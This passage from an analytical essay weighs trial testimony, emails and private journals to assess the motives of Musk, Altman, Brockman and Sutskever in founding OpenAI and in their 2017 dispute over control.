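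Musk replied nine minutes later: "Guys, I've had enough. This is the final straw." He said they could either do something on their own or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, but he would give no more money until they made a firm commitment to stay. Otherwise, he said, he would be a fool providing "free funding for you to create a startup". Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

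According to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Zilis told Brockman and Sutskever in October what Musk meant by a commitment: two more board seats, a promise not to quit for some time, and an agreement not to recruit colleagues away. They considered these terms but never accepted them. In a private journal entry on 6 November, Brockman wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out" and that converting the nonprofit without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

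### What the two sides told the jury

Musk testified that he had meant his majority to shrink quickly as investors joined. He said his co-founders had "gone back on what they had agreed on previously" and really wanted as much ownership as possible for themselves, Bloomberg Government reported.

Altman told the jury Musk had first suggested taking 90% of the shares. "It then softened, but it always was a majority," he said (Hairsine, *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company*, 2026). He described a "hair-raising" moment when the others asked Musk what would happen to his control if he died, and Musk said perhaps it should pass to his children. Sutskever testified that the push for a controlling stake "just felt aggressive to me" (Associated Press, *OpenAI chief Sam Altman makes a high-stakes appearance in his court bout*, 2026). Brockman said Musk wanted a large share because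 he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars.

The emails support part of each account. Brockman and Sutskever did go back on terms they had been ready to accept, and they admitted it in their email. But Musk had known since 28 August that they would not let one person keep absolute control of AGI. The 90% figure and the remark about his children are less certain, because they come from the defendants and the company.

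Brockman's journal also gives Musk some support on the question of money. In September 2017 Brockman seems to have both feared a dictatorship and wanted to be rich. He called the negotiation the "only chance we have to get out from Elon" and asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He thought accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both their ability to choose and "the economics", according to Fortune (2026).

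Musk's behaviour in 2017 is of limited use in explaining why OpenAI was founded in 2015. By 2017 he had paid for much of OpenAI (he told Brockman that November that he had supplied 70% of the cash), and an investor in that position often wants control for ordinary reasons. OpenAI also says he told the others that he had suffered in the past from not having control. He may have been content with one vote when OpenAI had only a handful of researchers, and wanted more once it looked like a company that might build AGI.

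Musk tried to buy DeepMind before OpenAI existed, and he later proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla and founded xAI. A person who wanted to control AGI all along would probably have done these things. But if that was his motive, losing DeepMind helps explain the founding of OpenAI even better, because DeepMind was the laboratory he had failed to get.

### Altman's ambition

In his lawsuit, Musk gave a less flattering explanation of Altman's part, alleging that Altman had mirrored everything Musk had ever said about AI to win his trust. Hao repeats this allegation in her account of the Menlo Park dinner and attributes it to Musk's complaint, so her book isn't independent evidence for it.

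The timing fits the accusation. Musk called AI the biggest existential threat in October 2014, and Altman used very similar words four months later. But both men had also recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in the summer of 2014, which could explain the similar wording. Altman's admiration for Musk was also probably real. He later wrote that a tour of the SpaceX factory had shown him what conviction looked like.

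If ambition drove Altman, we would expect him to have sought a leading position, and he did. He put himself on every governing body he proposed in 2015, became co-chair, and competed with Musk in 2017 to be chief executive. Money seems to have mattered less to him than position. In August 2018 he told Musk that he was inclined not to take shares in the new company, though he might want some if OpenAI built "something valuable" that wasn't AGI.

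Musk's lawyers attacked Altman's honesty at length. Sutskever confirmed that in 2023 he had written to OpenAI's board about Altman's "consistent pattern of lying", and two former directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, also described concerns about his truthfulness. These accounts are a good reason to be careful with Altman's testimony, but they are weaker evidence of what he was thinking in 2015, when Sutskever trusted him enough to leave Google.

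In the most cynical version of this explanation, Altman cared only about running an important laboratory and mentioned Google because he knew it would persuade Musk. Google would still have played a part, since mentioning it could work only because Musk already feared the company. Losing DeepMind to Google may well have been one reason for that fear.

### Brockman and Sutskever

Brockman's plans had the least to do with Google. According to Lopatto and Lawler, he testified that he told Altman as he was leaving Stripe that he was considering "an AI thing", and that Altman was considering one too. This was before the dinner with Musk. Brockman was recalling the conversation eleven years later, but he had no obvious reason to invent it, because whether he was already interested in AI made little difference to his defence.

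Brockman might therefore have started something in AI even if Google had never bought DeepMind, though it would probably have been smaller. He wasn't an AI researcher, and he needed people like Sutskever, who needed somebody to pay for computers. It is uncertain whether Brockman and Altman could have found another donor as willing as Musk. According to Brockman, Musk tried four times to get Bill Gates to contribute, and Gates never came to the office.

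Sutskever's reasons are harder to establish. He turned down Google's $6 million offer and joined OpenAI despite his misgivings about Musk. He had worked at Google, so a complaint from him about how it treated safety would be useful evidence, but the published 2015 emails contain none. His shared fear of a Hassabis dictatorship appears in writing only in September 2017, in an email meant to persuade Musk. He may simply have wanted to build AGI with people he liked.

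### Who wanted to be "Kings of AI"?

Private notes from the lawsuit suggest a blunter motive. The writer describes "race dynamics vs Demis + brain + whatever", concludes "gotta get there first", and later adds that "Being the Kings of AI is not so bad". PC Gamer attributes the notes to Altman, mocks him for delusions of grandeur, and wonders whether "brain" means neural chips, though it almost certainly means Google Brain.

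Brockman is more likely to be the author. The document entered the court file on 6 January 2026, the month in which Brockman's diary and his deposition about it became public (Swift, 2026, *Diary of OpenAI co-founder threatens trouble in looming US trial against Musk*). The notes have the same clipped style as the journal entries that OpenAI published that month, and nobody seems to have reported a diary by Altman. The writer also answers somebody who thinks "we should have been more ok with giving it to Elon". That line makes more sense coming from Brockman, who had helped write the email that ended the talks with Musk.

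Some of the sentences in Brockman's journal may not be his own. He used it partly to take notes on meetings, and the entry for 6 November 2017 records remarks by Altman, Sutskever and Musk, some without quotation marks. He testified that the journal consisted of stray thoughts that sometimes contradicted each other. The line about kings could be his ambition, someone else's remark, or an idea he was briefly considering.

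The notes are undated, but the writer says Musk has "now given it to us", which suggests they were written in late 2017 or 2018. They are decent evidence that by then someone at OpenAI enjoyed the thought of beating Hassabis, but they can't show why anyone joined in 2015.

### What each side gained from its story

Everyone who testified about the founding had something to gain from describing it in a particular way. Fortune (2025) explained that the case was expected to depend on whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, a legally binding arrangement to use them for a public purpose. Musk therefore needed to describe the founding as an effort to protect humanity. Saying that he wanted another laboratory after losing DeepMind would have helped him much less, even if it was partly true.

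OpenAI needed to explain why a charity had become a business worth $852 billion. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports Altman's argument that only a for-profit company could raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI. Google's spending supported that argument, as did Musk's interest in a for-profit. Gonzalez Rogers had already seen evidence in March 2025 that Musk had himself considered converting OpenAI into a for-profit, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*.

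The two sides agreed about Google's importance, but they were mostly talking about different years. Musk described a moral danger he saw by 2015, while OpenAI described how much it cost to compete from 2017 onwards. OpenAI's account could be entirely true even if nobody had thought about Google when the laboratory started. Their agreement therefore adds little to the evidence from Altman's email of May 2015, which he wrote before either side had a case to argue.

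Witnesses are more convincing when they admit something that weakens their own side's case. Musk did this when he agreed under cross-examination that running an AI company for profit creates "some safety risk" and that xAI has this problem too, but he was talking about the present. No witness seems to have made a comparable admission about the purchase of DeepMind, probably because neither side's lawyers had a reason to ask.

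### How much of the correspondence the exhibits cover

Both sides also quoted selectively. Musk's lawyers wrote in a court filing that he had insisted OpenAI remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor". OpenAI replied by publishing notes of the September 2017 call, in which Musk asks how to get from a nonprofit to something that is "essentially philanthropic endeavor and is B-corp or C-corp". He was discussing how to leave the nonprofit form, though he also said that the nonprofit should still exist in some way.

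OpenAI was selective too. The timeline in its December 2024 post begins in November 2015 with Musk questioning the nonprofit, so it leaves out Altman's proposal and his remark about Google. The company also hid the name of the person who, according to Musk's December 2018 email, had humanity's future in his hands. The trial exhibit shows the name was "Demis". OpenAI may have removed it out of courtesy, but anyone who relied on the post would have underestimated how much Musk worried about Hassabis.

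The trial made more of the correspondence public, but far from all of it. By 1 May The Verge had described about 80 documents, with exhibit numbers as high as 1,444. Nobody can calculate the missing share from these figures, because lawyers often skip exhibit numbers, and those in this case later released more documents. The exhibits they chose mostly concern money, ownership and promises.

The biggest gap in the published emails about OpenAI is the sixteen months between Google's purchase of DeepMind in January 2014 and the first of those emails in May 2015. If Musk wrote to a friend in January 2014 that he would build his own laboratory because he had lost DeepMind, the message falls outside the period that the lawyers were arguing about. It would be in his files or those of Nosek, Hassabis or Page, and of these four only Musk was a party to the case.
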